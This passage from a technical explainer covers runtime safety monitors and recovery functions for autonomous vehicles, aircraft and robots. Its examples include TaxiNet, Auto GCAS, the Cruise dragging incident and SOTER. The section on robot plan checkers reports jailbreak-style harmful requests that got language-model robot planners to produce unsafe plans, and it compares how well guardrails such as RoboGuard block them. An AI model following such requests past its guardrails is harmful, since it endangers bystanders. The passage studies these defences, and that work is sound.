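If a monitor rejected images at random, about 20% of its rejections would be correct, and the two input monitors did only slightly better. The activation monitor's rejections were correct nearly twice as often, which supports Guérin and colleagues' view that monitors should look for errors directly. Together, the three monitors caught about half the errors, but they also rejected images that the network got right, amounting to 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that this leaves the system available too rarely for safety-critical use. The position monitor, however, is meant to enforce the operational design domain, so it should reject an image taken outside the approved approach even if the network gets it right.

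The image-property monitor caught many more errors when the researchers corrupted the images, but often by rejecting nearly every image. With the mildest noise, it rejected 99.8% of images, although the network was right on 68% of them. But with a medium level of "frosted" blur, which raised the network's error rate to 39%, the monitor caught only about one error in six.

Missed objects are especially hard to detect because the network produces no output for a monitor to check when it misses one. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor for a lidar network that detects road users. The monitor summarises the network's internal activations over four successive frames, covering 1.5 seconds, and outputs the probability that the network has missed something in the road ahead. The network missed at least one object in 15% of test frames. When set to catch 95% of those frames,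 the monitor also raised false alarms on 76% of the remaining frames. It would therefore raise an alarm on about 79% of all frames, and only 18% of those alarms would be correct.

A single-frame version had a false-alarm rate of 82%, so using multiple frames helped only a little. The network's own confidence score did worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because frames with a missed object tend to be crowded, and a crowded frame usually contains at least one object that the network detects with high confidence. They present their monitor as a low-overhead supplementary signal, which is a fair description given the results.

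### How false alarms add up

A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 1% of them produce a false alarm, a car that brakes at every alarm would brake needlessly 360 times an hour, or once every ten seconds on average, which passengers would not tolerate.

The usual remedy is to act only after several alarms in a row. But consecutive camera frames are nearly identical, so a shadow that confuses the monitor in one frame will probably confuse it in the next. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would have a one-in-a-million chance, and the car would brake needlessly about once in 28 hours. If instead each false alarm has an 80% chance of continuing into the next check, the 360 alarms form 72 episodes averaging five checks, and 64% of the episodes last at least three checks.

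| Alarms in a row before the car acts | Added delay | Distance covered at 20 m/s | Needless interventions per hour, independent alarms | Needless interventions per hour, persistent alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 m | 360 | 72 |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 4 m | 0.04 | 46 |
| 10 | 0.9 s | 18 m | Practically none | 10 |

The delay also applies to real errors. Cheng et al. (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception*, describe a car that keeps moving towards an object its network has missed until the monitor detects the miss, by which time full braking may be too late. The car in the wall example had 10 metres of margin, and a filter that waits for ten alarms would use it all. Filtering can also hide a real error that lasts only a few frames.

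Filtering reduces false alarms considerably, but not enough on its own. *LSRE* (2025) tested a monitor on 30 minutes of normal simulated driving, where every alarm was false. A filter that damps rapid changes in the alarm signal cut the share of frames with an alarm from 8.29% to 0.98%. At ten checks a second, that would still be about 350 flagged checks an hour, although many might belong to the same episode.

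Counting separate alarms per hour of driving is more informative than counting frames. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) counted alarms this way for monitors of four driving networks, comparing the networks' planned paths with recorded traffic. Its best monitor detected only 34% to 54% of the episodes in which a plan led to a collision when allowed one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% when allowed one every 30 seconds. The recordings lasted 50 minutes, too short to measure the monitor's performance at one false alarm an hour, which is closer to what a product would need.

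How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how disruptive each one is. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a lift whose doors must not close on a person, where false alarms are acceptable because passengers can nearly always take the stairs. Engineers can therefore improve a monitor by making its interventions less disruptive as well as making it more accurate.

### The taxiing demonstration

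A project in the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, combined independent sensors with interventions that cause little disruption. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, worked with Stanford University, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute to add monitors to a Boeing system that uses a neural network to guide an aircraft along a runway or taxiway.

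Boeing's network, TaxiNet, uses images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline and how far its nose points away from the line. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. A similar taxiing network described in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. It passes its estimates to a conventional steering controller, so the network is the only part that engineers cannot check by established methods.

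The monitors mostly avoid the question of whether the network has interpreted the image correctly. They estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline in other ways:

- A GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity and is the preferred source.
- A computer-vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS fails or becomes less accurate than the vision estimate.
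- An inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations if both of the others are unavailable.

A selector chooses the estimate with the highest confidence. A "contingency manager" then commands normal speed, slow or halt, based on the aircraft's current position and where it would come to rest if it stopped. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives both the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so a false alarm need not strand the aircraft on a runway. Another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, but the system uses it only to decide when to recover from a slowdown or halt, which is sensible because its signal is unreliable.

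The team created a fault by deliberately training the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and ran it at 16:00, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases, the monitors slowed or stopped the aircraft and, Cofer reports, maintained safety. The published results are videos and descriptions, and don't include the number of runs, the failure rate or the number of needless stops. The results show that the design can handle a fault its builders chose, but not how often it would handle other faults.

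The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that the components meet them. They also used the AGREE tool to check the contracts between components, which state what each one assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. These proofs cover the decision logic, but they do not establish that the GPS is accurate, that the painted line is visible, or that the brakes perform as assumed.

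The three position estimates are also not fully independent. The vision monitor resets the GPS position, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two, so a vision error can spread to both. The inertial estimate drifts as well. With the accelerometer error from the geofence example, it would be off by 1.5 metres in less than eight seconds.

Boeing has since moved on to tests with a Cessna Caravan, a small turboprop aircraft. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing demonstrated machine-learning taxiing in a joint project with the European Union's aviation regulator. According to Boeing (2025), pilots would still watch the aircraft and its surroundings constantly, as they do with an autopilot.

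### Checking a robot's plan before it acts

The taxiing monitors worked because sensors can measure an aircraft's distance from a line. Language-model planners write plans in words or short commands, and whether a step is dangerous often depends on the setting. A robot can safely carry a hammer to a workbench, but not to someone who wants to hurt a bystander.

RoboGuard, introduced in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), splits the checking of a robot's plan between a language model and an ordinary program. The robot's designer writes general rules in English, such as not to harm anyone and to avoid hazardous areas. During operation, the language model uses these rules and the robot's map of nearby places and objects to write specific constraints in temporal logic. If the map shows a person in a doorway, for example, one constraint might forbid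 the robot to drive there. This model never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious user cannot use them to make it ignore the rules. The program then steps through the proposed plan and tests it against the constraints. If the plan breaks one, the program substitutes a plan that complies.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with seven kinds of harmful request, mostly worded to get around the planner's own refusals. In simulation, the strongest attacks produced unsafe plans 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When attackers could also see RoboGuard's internal state, the rate rose to 5.2%. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard reduced the rate from 100% to zero in 35 trials, which by the rule of three is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. RoboGuard did not prevent the robot from completing safe tasks in either setting.

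The program provably always returns a plan that satisfies the constraints, whatever the planner proposes. But a language model writes the constraints, and the proof does not cover whether they are correct. RoboGuard's failures came from this step, for instance when the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. In one set of tests, the rate of unsafe plans rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the model had to write constraints without first reasoning step by step.

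RoboGuard also depends on the robot's perception. In one test, the researchers told the real robot to find a person and drive into them. The robot's map showed no people at first, so RoboGuard let it explore. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard wrote a constraint that stopped it from approaching. If the robot had failed to detect the person, RoboGuard would not have written that constraint.

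An independent comparison was less favourable. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested six plan checkers in a household simulator, with 300 safe tasks and 300 unsafe ones under five kinds of attack. The table gives the results for the text-only version of each checker.

| Checker | How it works | Unsafe tasks that ended in harm | Time added per safe task |
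|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% | – |
| AgentSpec | Tests each action against fixed rules | 35.6% | Practically none |
| RoboGuard | Tests the plan against constraints written by a language model | 23.9% | 7.6 s |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | A trained classifier reads the instruction | 20.1% | Under 1 s |
| EMBGuard | A trained classifier reads the instruction | 19.7% | Under 1 s |
| MADRA | Several language models debate the instruction | 13.4% | 9.7 s |
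| RoboSafe | A language model reasons about each action | 5.8% | 22.8 s |

RoboGuard halved the rate of harm in the household tasks but removed about 97% of unsafe plans in its developers' simulation. The two studies measured different things, since a simulated robot may fail to carry out an unsafe plan. The tasks also differed. Ravichandran and colleagues mainly tested where a robot goes and what it does to people, while the household tasks included risks of fire, poisoning and electric shock, which may need more detailed rules.

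RoboSafe hardly distinguished between safe and unsafe tasks. It intervened in 91% of the safe ones and 93% of the unsafe ones, so it seems the best of the six checkers only if the safe tasks are ignored. A robot guarded by RoboSafe completed 11% of its safe tasks, compared with 65% for an unguarded robot. Llama Guard blocked fewer than 3% of safe tasks and still cut harm by more than half, which makes it more useful for most purposes. Giving Llama Guard the robot's camera image as well as the instruction raised the rate of harm from 20.1% to 28.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary household scenes look harmless and weaken the effect of the warning signs in the text.

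Both studies used planners built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the rates could differ for current models. But Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison with DeepSeek-V3.2, a newer open model, and the checkers ranked in the same order.

Checks are easier to get right when the rules are narrow. *LabGuard* (2026) translates written laboratory rules into checks on a robot's actions. One check blocks any transfer that would mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, because the mixture gives off chlorine gas. This rule leaves far less to interpretation than "do not harm anyone", although the check still depends on correct information about what is in each bottle.

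How quickly any of these checkers responds limits what it can prevent. A household robot can wait 7.6 seconds before it starts to tidy a kitchen, but not when a child runs in front of it. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that monitors built on large vision-language models run only about one check a second, while a simpler anomaly detector can respond in less than a tenth of a second. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 1.5 metres between the slower checks, so it also needs a faster monitor that works from measured distances and speeds.

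## What the system does after the monitor triggers

Even when a monitor detects danger in time, the manoeuvre it triggers can cause harm. The recovery function must bring the system to a state that will stay safe and hold it there, and a separate rule must determine when the primary controller regains control. Engineers must settle both in advance, because a takeover may leave only a second or two to act.

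### Choosing a safe state

A safe state can be a standstill, a circle over clear ground or, in space, a drifting orbit around another spacecraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe a spacecraft that must keep its distance from a neighbour in orbit. At the right speed, it drifts around the neighbour in an ellipse without firing its thrusters. If the neighbour circles the Earth every 90 minutes and the spacecraft is 100 metres directly above it, the right speed is about 23 centimetres per second relative to the neighbour. The ellipse is twice as long as it is wide, so the two never come closer than 100 metres. But a slight push would disturb this path, so the recovery function still needs a controller to correct it.

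Most safe states depend on more than that, and each becomes dangerous in some circumstances.

| Recovery | What it depends on | When it becomes dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Braking to a stop | Brakes and grip | Traffic behind cannot stop, or the vehicle halts on a railway crossing |
| Hovering | Motors, battery and a position estimate | The battery runs low or the position estimate drifts |
| Landing | A height measurement and clear ground | There are people, traffic or water below |
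| Climbing | Speed, engine power and free air above | The aircraft is slow enough to stall, or another aircraft is overhead |
| Pulling over | Perception, steering and a free space | Somebody is beside or under the vehicle |
| Shutting down | Almost nothing | The system needs power to stay safe |

The two Amazon drones in Oregon illustrate the last row. They stopped their propellers, as a drone should after landing, while they were about 200 feet up.

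Even braking can cause a crash. Suppose a car stops in its lane just past a bend, and the next driver arrives at 30 metres per second, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. That driver needs 101 metres to stop. If the bend hides the stationary car until it is 80 metres away, the second car will hit it at about 18 metres per second.

Pulling over would avoid that collision, but the car would have to find a free space, check that nobody is in the way and steer there. A recovery function that has to perceive more is harder to verify, and if it shares cameras or neural networks with the primary controller, both could fail from the same cause.

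### How Auto GCAS avoids the ground

The recovery function of the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) needs no cameras and makes the same manoeuvre every time. The system is designed to prevent a common kind of accident, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground after losing consciousness, becoming disoriented or concentrating too hard on a target. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that the US Air Force had 34 such F-16 crashes between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

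The monitor triggers when the predicted recovery path meets the mapped terrain. The system then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity). It has to roll first because pulling up while upside down would steer the aircraft towards the ground.

If the aircraft keeps a constant speed v, the height it loses in the pull-up is

height lost = (v²/g) × ln[(n − cos θ)/(n − 1)]

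where θ is the dive angle, n is the pull in multiples of gravity and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. In a 45-degree dive at 200 metres per second, a 5 g pull-up costs about 290 metres. If the roll takes one second, the aircraft loses another 140 metres before the pull-up begins.

An aircraft that could pull only 2 g would lose about 1,050 metres in the pull-up alone, and might then be unable to climb over the next ridge. Two US Air Force theses, *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* (2016) and Gahan's *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft* (2019), therefore developed and flight-tested versions with several escape paths. Hobbs and colleagues describe a popular rule for such systems, to wait until only one escape path remains and then take it just before it closes.

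### Why avoiding the ground comes third

The first of Auto GCAS's three priorities is to do no harm. In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro defines this as never causing a loss of control, exceeding the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or putting either in danger. The system therefore does not act when the aircraft is refuelling in flight, is flying too slowly, or has its nose too high relative to the airflow.

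Auto GCAS also does not act if it detects that a subsystem it depends on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a faulty navigation unit, which could lead the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. NASA's Safeguard, by contrast, ended the flight if it lost a GPS source. Both choices are reasonable, because an F-16 nearly always has a pilot who can fly it safely, while Safeguard's designers could not count on a working autopilot.

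The second priority, not interfering, means letting pilots fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation. The system does not act during landings, and the pilot can stop a recovery at any time or switch the system off. This means a disoriented pilot could cancel a correct recovery. But Fabara describes a separate function, the Pilot Activated Recovery System, that lets disoriented pilots start a recovery themselves before a collision is imminent.

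These priorities seem to have helped pilots accept the system. In *Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas), an Air Force Safety Center engineer recalls that pilots at first disliked the idea of a computer flying their aircraft, but later spoke of friends who would probably be alive if their aircraft had had the system.

### The flight tests and the 2016 rescue

Sources differ on how many automatic recoveries the flight tests included. Shapiro reports 1,670 recoveries in 103 flights, with no failures, in testing that ended in 2010. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives about 1,600 in 141 flight hours, and Fabara gives more than 2,000. The first two figures may differ only by rounding. Fabara's may include recoveries from another part of the project.

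None of the 1,670 recoveries failed, which gives 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that fewer than about one in 557 would fail under the same conditions. The tests included the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada, but the crews chose the dives and were ready to intervene. The figure therefore applies to the manoeuvre once it has started, and not to crashes that the system might fail to predict, for instance because of an error in the terrain map.

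The rescue of the unconscious student over Arizona happened on 5 May 2016, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*. The student, from an allied country, was training with the Arizona Air National Guard and had passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. He could not respond when his instructor, in another aircraft, radioed him to recover at 12,500 feet, 11,000 feet and 9,000 feet, or when a recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude" and then "pull up".

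Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third radio call. Shapiro says that the student was less than four seconds from death and that the aircraft had fallen below 4,400 feet. Lockheed Martin says that the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder on the controls. The instructor could not tell at first whether the student or the system had saved the aircraft. The cockpit display recording later showed that the student had lost consciousness and the system had engaged.

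### How many aircraft and pilots it has saved

Published totals differ. The main ones appear in The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022), in the Air Force Safety Center's figures as Cremedas reports them, and on Lockheed Martin's website. The latest dated count is in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a Russian-language report on Israel's decision to buy the system for its F-16s.

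| Date | Source | Aircraft saved | People saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | The Aviationist | 12 F-16s and 3 F-22s | Not given |
| November 2022 | Cremedas, from the Air Force Safety Center | 11 F-16s and 3 F-22s | 15 |
| Undated | Lockheed Martin | 12 F-16s | 13 |
| 2 December 2026 | NEWSru.co.il, from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division | 12 F-16s | At least 13 |

An F-22 has one seat, so 12 of the 15 people in the Safety Center's count must have been in the 11 F-16s, one of which carried two people. The Aviationist's figure of 12 F-16s may be a count of people, not aircraft. One more F-16 save after November 2022 would explain the latest total of 12 aircraft and 13 people.

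All three F-22 pilots landed safely, but Lockheed Martin considers only one of the cases a definite save. Adding one to three F-22s to the latest F-16 count gives a total of 13 to 15 aircraft and 14 to 16 people. The December 2026 count may be older than its date, because it matches the one on the company's undated web page.

The Air Force expected the system to save 14 F-16s and 10 lives over the remaining life of the fleet. It has already saved more than 10 lives and close to 14 aircraft. But a count of saves omits the crashes the system failed to prevent, and it gives no rate per flying hour. Shapiro describes how, in 2003, Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that a study of the then-halted programme had also left out flying hours. Mapes added them, and his analysis helped to revive the programme. Comparing ground collisions per flying hour in F-16s with and without Auto GCAS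 would give better evidence than the saves alone.

Even so, the case for the system is strong. It takes over only when a crash is seconds away, so most of the people it is credited with saving would probably have died without it. Kevin Price, a former F-16 pilot at the Air Force Research Laboratory, goes further in Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, saying the system has "essentially solved" ground collisions for the newer US F-16s.

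### Why the F-16 is a favourable case

Auto GCAS is good evidence that a simple recovery function can protect a system whose primary controller nobody can verify. But it has two advantages that many autonomous systems lack.

Mountains do not move, so engineers can map them before a flight, and climbing nearly always leads away from them. Other aircraft are harder to avoid because their positions keep changing. A combined system that prevents collisions with both passed its flight tests in 2017, but Wetsig reports that it could not enter service because it lacked a suitable data link for aircraft to exchange their positions. A combined system must also avoid climbing away from a mountain into another aircraft.

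The other advantage is that the primary controller is a trained human who seldom needs rescuing. With more than 600 F-16s equipped, 12 saves in about 12 years is roughly one per 600 aircraft-years. If one recovery in 557 failed, the upper limit from the flight tests, a fleet that needed rescuing this rarely would lose an aircraft about once in 334,000 aircraft-years. With the same recovery system, a learned controller that needed rescuing once a day would crash, on average, after about a year and a half. A recovery function that is excellent for a competent pilot could therefore be inadequate for a poor learned controller, so engineers still need evidence about how often the primary controller needs rescuing.

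### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

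Cruise told NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, in its recall filing that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, after which the car was supposed to move out of traffic. The engineering firm Exponent, whose analysis Cruise published in January 2024, found that one of the car's cameras had captured the woman's legs. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track her. Exponent also judged that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

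The car was already stationary, so the recovery function moved it from a fairly safe state to one that depended on faulty perception. Pulling over is often sensible because a stopped car can cause another crash. But after an impact, a car should have good evidence that nobody is underneath before it moves. Safeguard has this kind of default at take-off, signalling a violation until it has enough evidence that the drone is in the right place.

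Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a collision like this one. The company estimated that, without the change, a crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without such a crash to show, through driving alone, that the rate was below that level. Road tests would rarely produce this kind of collision, so it is essential to analyze the possible kinds of collision.

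California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so there is little evidence of how the new response performs in driverless service. It would also be unsuitable for some crashes, because a car that has stopped on a railway crossing or caught fire may need to move.

### The Waymo cars that waited for help

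On 20 December 2025, stopped Waymo cars added to congestion in San Francisco during a power cut that affected about 130,000 electricity customers and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. The company reported that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that some also sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived together that replies were slow and cars were left waiting. Waymo paused its service and had the cars pull over and park before returning them to their depots in groups.

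Stopping to ask a person works well when one car is confused, but less well when a power cut confuses many cars at once, because they all depend on the same staff. Suppose a company has 800 cars and its staff can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help after every hour of driving, which produces about 13 requests a minute and hardly any queue. In a power cut, each car asks after every ten minutes of driving. The queue then grows until only 400 cars are moving, because 400 cars asking every ten minutes produce the 40 requests a minute that the staff can handle. The other 400 are stationary, and each waits about ten minutes for an answer.

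Hiring more staff would shorten the queue, but many of them would have little to do on normal days. Waymo chose instead to reduce the number of requests. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was smaller, and would revise them for its current scale. It also began updating its software to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and said it would improve its emergency plans.

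This remedy returns more authority to the primary controller. It is reasonable if the 7,000 crossings were as safe as they seem, but it removes a human check in unusual conditions. Another option is to keep the check and have the car wait where it does not block traffic, although the car would again need perception to find such a place.

### When to return control

A Waymo car waiting for an answer is in what Hobbs and colleagues call a latched recovery, which continues until a separate release condition is met, such as a person's approval, a fixed time or a particular state. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. It does not check whether the pilot is conscious, but it can intervene again if the aircraft starts another dive. In an unlatched design, the primary controller regains control as soon as the condition that triggered the takeover clears.

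Returning control too early can cause chatter, or rapid switching between controllers, because the primary controller may steer the vehicle straight back towards the danger. Chatter can wear out motors and brakes, and each handover may jolt the vehicle, which is a particular concern when a system cuts off adaptive behaviour.

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, present a programming framework for robots with rules for switching in both directions. The monitor checks the system every Δ seconds:

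- The recovery function takes over if any possible command could take the system out of the safe set within 2Δ.
- The primary controller gets control back once the system is in a smaller "safer" region, from which no possible command could take it out of the safe set within 2Δ.

The rule looks two periods ahead because one period may pass before the next check and another before the recovery function acts. Desai and colleagues proved that the system stays in the safe set if the recovery function can keep it there and runs on time. They also require the recovery function to bring the system into the safer region eventually, so that the primary controller can take over again.

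The rule guarantees the primary controller only one period of control before the next possible takeover. In the drone experiments, the safer region was as large as the rule allowed, so the same boundary was used for taking control and returning it. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that frequent checks and a large safer region can increase switching, and they leave the best settings to future work.

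A gap between the two boundaries, called hysteresis, reduces the switching. Suppose a faulty controller keeps flying a drone towards a wall at its top speed of 5 metres per second, and the monitor checks every half second. If we ignore the time the drone needs to change speed, the recovery function must take over within 5 metres of the wall. It then backs the drone away at 1 metre per second.

If the primary controller regains control when the drone is 5 metres from the wall, the drone is 2.5 metres from the wall at the next check and needs 2.5 seconds to back away. The cycle takes three seconds, so there are 20 takeovers a minute. If the primary controller regains control only at 9 metres, the cycle takes six seconds and there are 10 takeovers a minute.

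A minimum dwell time also limits how often the recovery function takes over. If every recovery must last at least ten seconds, there can be no more than six takeovers a minute. The minimum should apply only to the recovery function, because a primary controller guaranteed ten seconds of control could crash before the monitor was allowed to act.

Neither remedy fixes a controller that makes the same mistake every time it regains control. After several takeovers in quick succession, it is safer to leave the recovery function in charge until someone finds the cause. Hobbs and colleagues describe latched systems, which allow this by requiring a reset supervised by a person.

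SOTER's battery monitor leaves a wide gap between the charge at which the drone lands and the charge at which it may resume its mission. It lands the drone when the remaining charge, minus the most the drone could use in the next two periods, is less than a landing might need. If a landing needs up to 12% of the battery and two periods use up to 1%, the drone lands when its charge falls below 13%. It may resume its mission only when the charge is above 85%. A narrow gap would be risky because a battery's voltage often rises when the motors stop, which can make a nearly empty battery look fuller.

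Desai and colleagues also measured how much the protection slowed a drone flying a short course. The drone took an average of 10 seconds with the fast, unverified controller, which sometimes hit obstacles. It took 24 seconds with the recovery function alone and 14 seconds when SOTER switched between the two. Promptly returning control to the fast controller preserved most of its speed advantage.

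A longer test in simulation was less reassuring. Over 104 hours and about 1,500 kilometres, the primary controllers were in control more than 96% of the time, and recovery functions prevented 109 potential failures. But the drone crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. If those crashes were separate from the 109 prevented failures, about one takeover in four failed.

In all 34 crashes, the monitor had ordered the switch, but the computer had not run the recovery function soon enough. The simulated obstacles stood still, their positions were known, and there was no wind, so the crashes came from a fault in timing alone. Desai and colleagues think a real-time operating system, which runs critical tasks by fixed deadlines, would prevent such crashes. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues later adapted the framework to the widely used Robot Operating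 System and reported in *SOTER on ROS* (2020) that it kept several simulated robots safe.

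## Switching adaptive behaviour on and off

A recovery function replaces the primary controller completely. Engineers can also limit when an adaptive controller retunes itself and how much effect the retuning has. An accident on 15 November 1967 destroyed a NASA X-15 rocket plane with an early adaptive controller and killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only accident to kill the crew of an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

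The X-15 flew through both dense and very thin air, so the same movement of a control surface could have very different effects. The MH-96 controller compensated by adjusting its own gain, or how strongly it responded to errors. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, explain that the controller raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate at a frequency that signalled instability, and then lowered it. This kept the gain as high as possible but also kept the aircraft close to instability.

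The method worked well for years. Only one of the three X-15s had the MH-96 adaptive control system, and pilots generally rated that aircraft as good as the other two or better, especially during re-entry. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that the system was highly reliable over 65 flights.

On Adams's flight, an electrical disturbance at 85,000 feet slightly degraded control. The aircraft's heading then drifted, and was 15 degrees to the right at the peak altitude of 266,000 feet. About half a minute before Adams reported a spin, a flight controller told him that he was in good shape. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was then diving upside down at Mach 4.7. The MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a sustained oscillation that prevented further recovery, and the X-15 broke apart at about 65,000 feet.

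Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight in 2008. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface, and the simulated aircraft drifted, spun and went into a limit cycle much as the real one had. With a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft completed the same flight safely. They conclude that all of the nearly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. The simulation cannot support that conclusion, because the 80% loss is an assumption and the simulation did not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin.

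The controller was not the only thing that went wrong, and a better adaptive controller would not have fixed the instruments. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, describe failures in electrical power, flight control and instruments that they say strongly affected the pilot's decisions. They also identify flaws in the design of the interface between pilot and aircraft.

### When a learned controller can change

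A fixed learned controller learns only during development, so engineers can test the exact parameters that will run in service. Wilkinson and colleagues add that developers should show they have disabled updating, so that the controller cannot start adapting by accident.

Other controllers learn between missions but stay fixed during each one. A delivery company might retrain its drones' planner every month on recent flights. Engineers can test each new version before release, although frequent releases leave less time for testing.

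An adaptive controller changes while it operates, so two identical aircraft can behave differently after flying different manoeuvres.

Gain scheduling resembles adaptation but is much easier to check. The controller takes its settings from a stored table according to speed, altitude and similar measurements, and engineers can test each set of settings in the conditions it is meant for. But no table can list every way a wing might break, which is the reason Jacklin (2008) gives in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* for using learning algorithms to handle damage.

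### What the switch controls

Suppose a controller's command has a conventional part, c, and an adapted part, W × x, where x is a measurement and W is a weight that the controller learns:

command = c + W × x

"Switching adaptation off" could then mean several things, each with its own risk.

| What the switch controls | Effect | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Whether W updates | W stays at its latest value | A bad value remains in use |
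| Whether the adapted part is used | The command returns to c | The command changes suddenly |
| How large the adapted part may be | W × x cannot exceed a cap | The correction may be too small for serious damage |
| What happens to W afterwards | W is kept or reset to zero | A kept value may be out of date, and a reset one must be learned again |

If W is 0.5 and x is 8, switching off the adapted part removes 4 units from the command at once. The resulting jolt in motion or load is the disengagement transient. Fading the adapted part out over two seconds would soften the jolt but leave a faulty command partly in effect during that time.

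Designers also need conditions for allowing adaptation. In NASA's tests with an F-15 fighter in the 2000s, the neural network could operate only between 15,000 and 35,000 feet and between Mach 0.55 and 0.95. The pilot also chose one of two sets of limits. One allowed up to 2.1 g of vertical acceleration and roll rates of up to 75 degrees per second, and the other allowed up to 5 g and 300 degrees per second. If any measurement went outside the chosen limits, the aircraft reverted to conventional control.

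Healthy sensors are another condition for adaptation, because a controller with a faulty sensor can learn to correct an error that does not exist. The F-15's engineers doubted its sideslip signal, which measures how far the nose points to one side of the direction of travel, so they let the pilot choose among several sources. A system can also wait to adapt until a fault detector reports a failure, as in the triggered design that Wilkinson and colleagues studied, or until the operator consents. The F-15's pilot consented by selecting a network on a cockpit display.

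### How the F-15's controller learned

The project, called the Intelligent Flight Control System, aimed to help pilots control a damaged aircraft. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, describe how its controller worked. The pilot's stick and pedal movements passed through a reference model, a formula for how the aircraft should respond. A conventional controller calculated the control-surface movements needed to produce that response and corrected some of the remaining error. The neural network then added its own correction:

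U = W₁B₁ + W₂B₂ + …

Each B is an input, such as a sensor reading or a command, and each W is the weight the network gives it. The network was therefore just a weighted sum, much simpler than the image networks in self-driving cars. The computer updated each weight 80 times a second according to the law

rate of change of W = −G × (Z × B + L × |Z| × W)

Z is the learning signal, which combines the current error in the aircraft's motion, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. G is the adaptation gain, which sets how fast the weights change. The first term in the brackets moves the weight to reduce the error. The second pulls the weight back towards zero, with a strength that depends on L.

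With B = 1, Z = −2, G = 0.1 and L = 0.5, a weight that starts at zero grows at 0.2 per second. Its growth slows to 0.1 per second when it reaches 1, and it never exceeds B/L, which is 2. Without the second term, the weight would keep growing as long as the error lasted. A larger G speeds up learning but does not change the final value in this example.

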